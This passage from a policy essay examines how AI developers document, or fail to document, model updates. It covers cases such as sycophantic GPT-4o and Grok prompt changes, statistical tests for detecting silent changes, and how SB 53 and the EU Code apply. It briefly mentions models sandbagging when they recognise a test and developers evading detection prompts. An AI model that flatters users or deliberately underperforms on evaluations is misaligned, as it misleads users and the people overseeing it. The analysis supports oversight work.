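- It refers readers to an earlier document for the safeguards, and that document refers them to another.
- It doesn't make clear which version or reasoning effort the developer tested.

An addendum with some of these problems can still be useful. The October 2025 addendum was late and left out severe risks, but it compares two versions fairly and includes results that make the new one look worse. An unexplained severe-risk rating is more serious, because readers can't tell whether the developer checked the new version or assumed that nothing had changed. The GPT-5.1 addendum doesn't explain its biology rating, but the rating was already High and OpenAI kept the matching safeguards, so the main danger was that the model's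 risk had risen even higher. An unexplained "below High" rating would be worse, because the developer might have left out safeguards that the new version needed.

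## Detecting updates that were never announced

Developers publish addenda only for the updates they choose to document. After an unannounced update, outsiders have to notice the change in the model's behaviour or wait for the developer to explain it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each explained such changes afterwards.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

| Service | In use | What changed | Deliberate or a fault? | Explained |
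|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025 | Weights | Deliberate | 2 May 2025 |
| Grok on X | From 14 May 2025 | System prompt | Deliberate, but xAI hadn't authorised it | 16 May 2025 |
| Grok on X | 7–8 July 2025 | Old instructions, brought back by a code update | Fault | 11 July 2025 |
| Several Claude models | August to early September 2025 | Serving | Three faults | September 2025 |
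| Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Deliberate | When it took effect |
| Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Handling of earlier reasoning | Fault | 23 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | System prompt | Deliberate | 23 April 2026 |

Only the GPT-4o update changed a model's weights.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked useful alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

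OpenAI's tests of the GPT‑4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

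Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people had used three versions under the name GPT-4o: the old one, the new one, and the new one with a different system prompt. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. That promise can't cover accidental changes, such as OpenAI's shortening of a GPT-5.2 Thinking setting in January 2026.

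xAI blamed changed instructions for three Grok incidents in 2025. After the first, in February, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI gave the same explanation in May, when Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes, xAI then promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

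In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI said in a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that a code update had restored old instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in them. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from what Grok was using.

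Sometimes the model version stays unknown even after regulators get involved. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

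Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the systems that run its models. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August, according to the company's status notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). A second affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the first complaints had looked like normal variation.

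Some users suspected that Anthropic was serving a worse model to save money. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*). Outsiders had no direct way to check this claim.

The 2026 case involved three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking times could make the tool appear frozen. It explained the change in the product, but users disliked it and Anthropic reversed it.

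The second change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool delete it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The third was a system prompt instruction to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

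Anthropic's staff could read the code but couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug, and staff took more than a week to find its cause. The API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, wasn't affected, so testing it would have shown nothing wrong.

### How a two-sample test works

A different answer to the same prompt is weak evidence of an update, because a model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes most of the variation. Some remains because a server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

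A tester can check for an unannounced update by sending the same prompts many times, saving the answers and repeating the process later. A two-sample test estimates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model hadn't changed. The tester flags a change when that probability is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 1%, which is the false-alarm rate. The first set of answers has to come from before the update, so it's usually too late to start once users are complaining.

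Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, applies this to whole answers. It measures the similarity of two answers by comparing them token by token, then calculates:

difference = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the model hasn't changed, old and new answers should be about as similar to each other as answers within each set are, so the result should be close to zero.

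Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these values. They repeat this several times, average each token's log probability, and calculate how far the averages have moved between the old and new samples. To test whether the change could be chance, they pool the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a difference at least as large.

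Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to words takes far fewer requests than comparing the words it chooses. If an update lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 55%, a tester who sees the probabilities may need only a few answers to notice, rather than the great many needed when only the chosen word is visible.

#### A small example

Most APIs don't return log probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use only the first token of each answer. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the model's top choice. At a temperature close to zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same token every time, even after a small update, while a border input gives a mixture of the tied tokens. A tiny change in the weights can then make the model favour one of them.

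Suppose a tester finds a prompt to which a model replies "A" or "B" with equal probability. The tester collects 50 replies as a reference, then ten more each time they run the test, and raises an alarm if either token is missing from the new replies. If nothing has changed, the probability that all ten are the same is:

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512, or about 0.2%

The chance that the 50 reference replies miss one of the tokens is too small to matter. But even a test with a low false-alarm rate is likely to produce a false alarm eventually if the tester repeats it often.

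| New replies per test | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year, testing daily | False alarms a year, testing hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 91 | 2,190 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | Less than 0.001 | 0.02 |

A tester who uses ten replies can repeat the test after an alarm. The probability of two false alarms in a row is about four in a million.

If an update makes the model always answer "A", this test will detect it. If the update only shifts the balance to 90% "A" and 10% "B", all ten replies will match about 35% of the time, so a single test will miss the change about two times out of three. The 0.2% false-alarm rate also assumes that the model originally chose "A" and "B" equally often. If the original split was 80 to 20, the rate would be about 11%, so the tester should check the reference replies before relying on the lower figure.

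In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs, collect three new replies to each, and average the changes in frequency. For the same cost, using several prompts works better than repeating one many times.

### Accuracy and cost of the main methods

Early studies of changing models relied on sets of test questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2022 that a third of the machine-learning services they tested had shifted significantly. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), they compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. This took thousands of queries. The study also couldn't reveal an unannounced update under an unchanged name, because OpenAI had labelled the versions as different. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

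Newer methods are much cheaper. In both papers, Chauvin and colleagues tested them on small open-weight models they had altered by fine-tuning them, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

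| Method | Experiment | What the tester needs | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 2025 | Longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 2025 | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | 2026 | Longer answers | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | 2026 | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

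The 2025 experiment used five models and the 2026 one used nine, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, and a method might do better or worse on a frontier model. The new methods are still impressively sensitive, with border inputs scoring 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

Each method also has gaps in coverage. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 companies, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as one company serves it.) Border inputs work on more endpoints. Tests found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints, but the method fails when a service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

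A related problem is model substitution, in which a company sells access to one model and serves another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that, for each prompt, ranks one answer from the suspect service among several from a trusted copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly. The tester needs a trusted copy, so this works for open-weight models but not for GPT or Claude.

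Ristea and Mavroudis report that Cai and colleagues compared several substitution tests in 2025 and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The tool LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, but its designers wanted it to ignore small changes, so it is a poor detector of updates. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer, low-cost test for companies that resell model access.

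### What monitoring has found

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the weights to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The researchers had no independent record of real updates to check these results against, so they used a strict threshold. They counted a change only when the difference between one day's samples and the previous day's was at least 12 standard deviations above the usual difference for that endpoint. This should exclude most false alarms, but it could also have excluded small updates. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

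The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days using border inputs and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, had recorded the cause of one of these changes in its changelog. On 29 January, it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Software that still requested the old name would have kept working but received responses from the new model.

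### What a test result can't show

Detecting a change doesn't reveal its cause, because a new system prompt, fine-tuning, compression and a move to different chips can all shift the same probabilities. In one case on the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text.

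When a test signals that a model has changed, an outsider still can't tell whether the update crossed a compute threshold, because the result doesn't indicate how much compute the developer used. The cheapest tests react to a single step of fine-tuning, and they may react just as strongly to that as to a completely new model.

To learn whether risk rose, a tester has to measure risky behaviour, which takes many more requests. Suppose a model refused 90% of a set of harmful requests before an update and 85% afterwards. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

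7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. A tester can sensibly run a cheap test continuously and use the expensive one only after the cheap test signals a change, provided they collected the 680 answers from the old version before it was replaced.

Changes can also occur without triggering an alarm. The prompt "x" is harmless, so it probably wouldn't reveal that a developer had loosened a classifier that screens dangerous requests. A short prompt also wouldn't have detected the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after a user had left a session idle for an hour. Faults that affect few requests are hard to find. If 1% of requests go to a faulty server, ten test requests have about a 10% chance of reaching it at least once.

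A developer that wants to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and keep answering them in the old way. Other obstacles are less deliberate. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which raises the price of a one-token test, although OpenAI's own API still allowed one-token outputs.

### What snapshots and changelogs offer

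A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is a model version that API customers can request by its exact name. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. Customers who choose the snapshot avoid planned upgrades, and testers can compare old and new versions while both remain available.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on how well they document changes to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight developers keep a changelog, mostly of launches and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so small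 gaps between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

A snapshot may fix a model's weights while the systems around them keep changing. OpenAI's API returned a code with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded this code 69,600 times, keeping the prompt, account and settings constant. Even the steadiest snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in less than a fifth of its answers.

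Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code can't serve as a stable reference. The model's behaviour may not have changed each time the code did, since OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code covers. Log-probability tracking found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, which suggests that much of the variation in the code is harmless, though the two studies cover different months. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

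The same model name can also refer to different systems depending on which company hosts the model. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. Together AI discloses how much it has compressed the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not. A test on one host therefore doesn't establish whether the model changed on another.

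Linking the served model to the one in the system card is harder. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't link the two sets of names. Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic partial credit for stating that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. No developer in the study gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the developer had tested.

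The technology for this partly exists. Replicate, another hosting company, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new label. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running closed models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. An outside auditor could then check the signature without seeing the weights. This would be much stronger evidence than a statistical test, but it would be expensive and require the developer's cooperation.

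Contracts can hinder even simple tests. Abraham and Bucknall find that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors, which seems a reasonable addition to any law that relies on outsiders to notice a missing document.

### Why chat products are harder to check

None of the seven developers in the study with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A family name such as "GPT-5" isn't specific enough, because the chatbot and the API can use different versions, system prompts and safety classifiers under that name.

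Chat users also have less control over test conditions. They usually can't set the temperature or see token probabilities, and memory of earlier conversations can affect the answers. The product may send two identical messages to different models or include the user in a trial of a new version. Using a fresh account with memory switched off reduces these problems, but the tester still can't remove the hidden instructions or control which model answers.

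Developers have practical reasons not to tie chatbot users to a dated snapshot. A chatbot is easier to use if people don't have to choose among versions, and OpenAI could fix the sycophantic GPT-4o for everyone at once. Showing the current snapshot and the date of the last system prompt change in a settings menu would keep these advantages and let users check for changes missing from the release notes.

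For now, user complaints are often the first sign of a silent update in a chat product. They are most useful when users save the full conversation with its date and any model name shown. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples posted by users helped it find the Claude Code faults.

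## Sorting the changes that no trigger reaches

Someone who knows that a model has changed can work out whether the developer had to document the change. For many common changes, the answer is no or depends on how they interpret an undefined word. The table below applies all the tests to ten kinds of change.

The table assumes that the developer has revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU Code, and used 3×10^26 operations to train a model it sells in California and the EU. Any extra training uses less than a tenth of that amount. In the fine-tuning row, a small company instead modifies another developer's open-weight model.

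The state-law column shows whether the company owes a public transparency report. The EU column shows whether the original developer must write or revise any document, including one that only the AI Office sees. The one-third threshold never applies to the original developer, so that column shows what would happen if another company made the same change. "Disputed" means that informed readers could disagree or, in the last column, that practice varies.

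| Change | State-law trigger | EU duties of the original developer | One-third threshold | Usual voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Yes: it is a new frontier model | Yes: full documentation and a Model Report | No: a new base isn't a modification | Yes: a full system card |
| Point release on an old base | Disputed: it depends on "substantially" | Yes: revised documentation, plus a Model Report update if the risk case no longer holds | No: too little training | Yes: a card or an addendum |
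| Continued training under the same name | Disputed: the name makes no difference | Yes: the same duties as for a point release | No: too little training | Disputed: an addendum or only a release note |
| Looser safety classifier | Disputed: the main model's weights stay the same | Yes: the description of safeguards must stay current | No: no training of the main model | No: few changelogs flag safety changes |
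| New system prompt | No: a change of tone isn't substantial | No: a change of tone doesn't undermine the risk case | No: no training | No: a release note at most |
| New tool or higher reasoning effort | Disputed: the weights stay the same, but the last report may now be wrong | Disputed: the Code names both, but only material changes count | No: little or no training | No: usually a release note |
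| Compression for serving | No, if the model behaves as before | No, if the model behaves as before | No: little or no training | Disputed: some hosts disclose it |
| Distilled model below 10^26 operations | No: it isn't a frontier model | Yes: it needs documentation, probably as a new model | Disputed: it may not be a modification | Disputed: some small models share a larger model's card |
| Small fine-tune of an open-weight model | Disputed, but probably no: the fine-tuner used little compute of its own | No: another company made the change | No: far below a third | No: no document is customary |
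| Internal-only checkpoint | No: no outsider receives it | Disputed: some internal uses count as putting a model on the market | No: too little training | No: cards come with a release |

A new base model is the only change that certainly requires a public report under state law. Some of the other answers depend on what the change does. A new system prompt that dropped an instruction to refuse questions about weapons would belong with the looser classifier, and compression that damaged a model's refusals would move from "no" to "disputed".

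### Four cases in full

#### A looser biology classifier

A company's classifier blocks 98% of dangerous biology requests, but also 1% of harmless ones. Scientists complain, so the company adjusts it to block 90% of dangerous requests and 0.2% of harmless ones. The model answers one in five of the dangerous requests that get through.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered, per 1,000 | 4 | 20 |
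| Harmless requests blocked, per million | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Scientists get much better service, and dangerous answers increase fivefold. The company's test scores won't change if it tests the model without the classifier, as OpenAI does for some of its published scores.

Whether the company owes a report under state law is disputed, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model depends on training and the company has done no new training. One argument for requiring a report is that the safeguards no longer work as the last report described.

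The EU Code (Samwald et al.) is clearer. It requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their safety measures current and give it to the AI Office on request. If the company's Model Report relied on the 98% figure, the company must also reassess the risk and update the report before it loosens the classifier. The one-third threshold wouldn't apply even if another company made the change, because the change uses no compute to train the main model. Users would probably get a release note at most.

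#### Continued training that divides careful readers

A company trains an existing model further with reinforcement learning, using 6×10^24 operations (2% of the original compute), and keeps the model's name. The model's score on a 200-task cyberattack test rises from 41% to 48%. Its risk tier and safeguards stay the same, and the company's framework has no criterion for what counts as a substantial modification.

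Some careful readers would conclude that the company owes California a new report, because the old one summarises a cyber risk assessment whose main result is out of date. In the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Legislature wrote that it wanted the public to have "timely and accurate information".

Another careful reader would answer that "substantially" has to exclude some modifications, and that this one is a good candidate for exclusion because the company would reach the same conclusion about the risk and use the same safeguards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill calls for developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The company's earlier explanation is still accurate.

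The size of the test matters too. With 200 tasks, two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by up to 10 points, so the seven-point gain may be chance. With 2,000 tasks, the margin would be about three points, so the gain would almost certainly be real.

The second reader's argument is stronger on these facts. It would be much weaker if the company's next risk tier began at 50%, because the update would then have used up most of the safety margin that supported the earlier conclusion.

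In the EU, the company has to revise its technical documentation. If the new data changes the contents of its training-data summary, it has to update that too, within six months. It doesn't have to update the Model Report yet if the risk case still holds. If the model is among its most capable, a real gain would normally have to appear in the next six-monthly report. Another company that did the same training would use 2% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. Past practice suggests the public might get an addendum, possibly weeks late, or only a release note.

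#### A distilled model near the EU threshold

A company trains a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8×10^24 operations. The company's larger model, which uses 500 billion parameters for every token, generated some of the training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

| Tokens the larger model wrote | Compute used to write them | EU cumulative total | Presumed to carry systemic risk? |
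|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 2×10^24 | 6.8×10^24 | No |
| 6 trillion | 6×10^24 | 1.08×10^25 | Yes |

The European Commission counts the compute a larger model uses to write private training data for a small model, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The same small model can therefore fall above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations, depending on how much of its training text the larger model wrote. Discarded text also counts, so if the company kept only a third of what the larger model wrote, even 2 trillion tokens of usable text would add 6×10^24 operations and put the small model over the threshold.

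The company must document the small model in either case. Above the threshold, it could try to show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with the larger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on how the Code works, gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer shows that the largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little extra work to do on the smaller ones.

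No state requires a report, because even the higher total is about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Before its 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act would probably have required safety measures for the small model. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a rule for models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million. Training the small model would cost about $9 million, assuming H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation.

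The one-third threshold makes little difference here, because a company that distilled someone else's model this way used far more than 10^23 operations and would probably be the provider of a new model anyway. Voluntary documentation is uneven, and a small model may get only an appendix in a larger model's system card.

#### A checkpoint that only employees use

On 5 January 2027 a company gives its staff a new checkpoint that is much better at AI research. It withdraws the checkpoint on 20 February and never releases it.

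No state requires the company to publish a transparency report, because no outsider received the checkpoint. The company must still send California's Office of Emergency Services its confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment. If the next quarterly summary is due on 1 April, the office will receive it 40 days after staff stopped using the checkpoint. SB 53 also lets a company choose "another reasonable schedule". If the company reported every six months and its next summary was due on 1 July, the delay would be 131 days.

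The public can't request the summary, since SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must send the Legislature a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but that report doesn't cover internal-use assessments. A company's own framework can narrow the coverage further. OpenAI applies its framework to internal deployment "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

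In the EU, whether the checkpoint counts as placed on the market depends on how the staff used it. Using it only for experiments wouldn't count, but using it to decide which European customers lose their accounts probably would, because that affects people's rights. Using it to write code for a service the company sells might also count, but the Commission doesn't discuss that case. This gap matters because AI now writes most of the leading developers' code.

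The one-third threshold doesn't apply because the company modified its own model. A system card might eventually describe the internal use of a released model, but the company never releases this one.

### Where the gaps are

Some changes require no safety document under any of these laws, such as a new tone in the system prompt, careful compression and, on the narrower reading of state law, a small fine-tune. Most are harmless, but a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals can be dangerous and still use almost no compute. A hosting company that compresses an open-weight model badly may also not have to publish anything, because compression needs little or no training, so the company wouldn't have used 10^26 operations of its own.

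For other changes, regulators may receive documents that the public never sees. In the cases above, this happened with the internal checkpoint and could happen with the looser classifier. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a public notice that a biology filter has become weaker would help the people it is meant to stop. But users can't take a weaker safeguard into account if they don't know about it.

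Point releases and continued training are a different case, because the developer may decide by its own criterion whether the public gets a report. From January 2027, New York will also require large developers to address that criterion in their frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A framework with no criterion would then be open to challenge in two states.

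Illinois may be the first state to check how developers apply their criteria. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide unredacted versions of their published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor could compare a list of updates with the developer's criterion and ask why an update didn't lead to a report. If the developer had no criterion, the auditor could do little more than point that out. A first violation in Illinois can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

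### How small updates add up

Suppose a company promises a new report whenever an update raises its model's score on a 200-task cyberattack test by at least ten points. The version in its last report scored 40%. Each monthly update then adds four points.

| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the reported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the last report | 40% | — | — |
| First update | 44% | 4 | 4 |
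| Second update | 48% | 4 | 8 |
| Third update | 52% | 4 | 12 |
| Sixth update | 64% | 4 | 24 |

If the company compares each version with the previous one, its criterion never requires a new report. If it compares each version with the version the last report covered, the third update requires a new report.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also makes real progress look like chance variation. On a test of this size, a four-point gain is well within the range of chance, so the company could truthfully report no significant change for every update, even though the 24-point gain over six updates is far outside that range.

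Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If each of five updates lets through 20% more dangerous requests than the version before, the last version lets through about two and a half times as many as the original.

#### State law

The state laws add up training compute to decide whether a model is a frontier model, but they have no similar rule for adding up modifications. SB 53 requires a report for a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model". That phrase could mean the version now in service or the version that the last report described.

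Comparing each update with the last reported version fits the law's purpose better than comparing it with the version in service, because the report is supposed to describe the model people are using. The law's wording can be read to support using the version in service, since each update becomes an existing frontier model once the company deploys it. But under that reading, a company could replace most of a model's behaviour in small steps without reporting again. No court has settled this, so a careful developer would state in its framework which version it uses for comparison.

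#### The EU Code

The EU Code comes closer to counting changes cumulatively, because its six-month check measures change since the last Model Report. In the example, the AI Office would learn about the whole 24-point gain.

The Code's glossary also makes it harder to consider each version in isolation, because for risk assessment "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few safeguards. A signatory that claims a version is similarly safe to an earlier one must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. A 200-task test would make that claim hard to support, because its score can vary over a ten-point range by chance.

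Between full reports, signatories must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. They can define these by time, training compute, user access or the computing power available per answer. For example, a company could test again whenever its extra training since the last test added up to 1% of the original compute. Splitting the training into smaller rounds then wouldn't avoid a test, but the Code doesn't require companies to add the rounds together.

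OpenAI's public framework loosens the six-month rule slightly. Under the Code, a signatory can skip an update only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". It still measures change from the last update, so it would have to report the 24-point gain. But if a series of small changes made a model more deceptive without making it more capable, OpenAI's wording would let it skip an update that the Code requires. The public text is only a summary of OpenAI's EU framework, so the full version may be stricter.

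#### A time limit

A time limit can catch gradual change without measuring it precisely. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), required full testing after six months of fine-tuning even if effective compute hadn't grown fourfold. If effective compute grew by 25% a month, it would be 3.8 times the original after six months, so the time limit would trigger the tests just before the compute limit did.

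### Weighing the remedies

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues against using SB 53 as a national model, quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Copying SB 53's trigger into federal law, as Anthropic has proposed, would do little more for updates unless Congress defined "substantially modified". Three other remedies rely less on that phrase.

#### Triggers based on capability or risk

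Lawmakers could require a report when an update changes a measured capability or risk by a set amount. This would fit the advice Governor Newsom received before SB 53 passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends designing them around the outcome policymakers want, with a way to replace the metric itself as technology changes.

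The main cost is testing. Suppose a quick set of tests costs $50,000, a full assessment costs $2 million, and a company releases 24 updates a year. Fully assessing every update would cost $48 million. If the company ran the quick tests on every update and fully assessed only those with worrying results, say four, it would spend $9.2 million. The Code has a similar two-stage design, and most sensible laws would too.

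Even a good test can give the wrong result, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. A capability trigger also needs to include tests of refusals and safeguards, or it would miss an update that only made a model more willing to help with an attack.

#### Reports at fixed intervals

When reports are due at fixed intervals, nobody has to decide whether an update is substantial. The company knows in advance what reporting will cost, and each report can cover many small changes together, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do.

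Periodic reports can come too late for versions that companies replace quickly. OpenAI replaced the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT after 43 days. If a company reports every six months, the chance that a report date falls within a given 43-day period is about 24%. Quarterly reports would raise it to about 47% but take roughly twice the work. A report can still cover withdrawn versions, but by then the information is useful mainly to regulators and researchers.

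Fixed reporting intervals work better as a backstop for gradual change than as the only rule, because a developer that removes an important safeguard the day after a report shouldn't have six months to disclose it.

#### Compulsory public changelogs

A compulsory changelog would cover changes that the other remedies miss, including new prompts, tools and classifiers. Each entry could be short, listing the date, version, part of the service that changed and whether the developer repeated its safety tests. Outsiders who detected a change could then check whether the developer had recorded it.

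The Code already requires a changelog with each Model Report update, so signatories have some of the material for a public log. But those entries explain changes to the report and go to the AI Office. A public log would need to list changes to the product, including those that didn't lead to a report update.

Publishing the log could expose trade secrets or help attackers. For example, an entry stating that a company had loosened its biology classifier would encourage people whose requests had been blocked to try again. Lawmakers could allow redactions, as SB 53 does for other documents, or let a company describe a sensitive change publicly in general terms and give the regulator the details. Too many trivial entries could also hide the important ones, so the log would need a separate label for changes that affect safety.

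A changelog is only as reliable as the company that writes it. Outside tests could reveal a missing entry, but not whether an entry was complete. An auditor with access to the company's deployment records could check that.

Of the three remedies, changelogs seem the best place to start. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma: acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, but acting too late leaves people exposed to serious risks. A year of changelogs would show how often developers change their models and retest them. Lawmakers could use that evidence to set a capability trigger, whereas any number they chose today would be mostly a guess.

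#### When to leave minor changes undocumented

There is a strong case against requiring a full report on every change. If a company makes 200 changes a year and each report takes two working days, the reports would take 400 working days. Ten-minute changelog entries would take about 33 hours in total.

Requiring a report before every change could also make users less safe by delaying repairs like OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o. A law could let developers immediately deploy changes meant to reduce risk, then document them within a few days.

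Some changes have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT's router continuously, so it has no single update to report. A monthly summary would be more useful to readers than hundreds of nearly identical entries. Similarly, under the Code, the level of detail in an assessment should be in proportion to the risk.

A minor change should qualify for an exemption because of its measured effects, not because the developer calls it a change of tone. The developer should also measure those effects against the last version it documented, because otherwise all six updates in the cyberattack example would be exempt.
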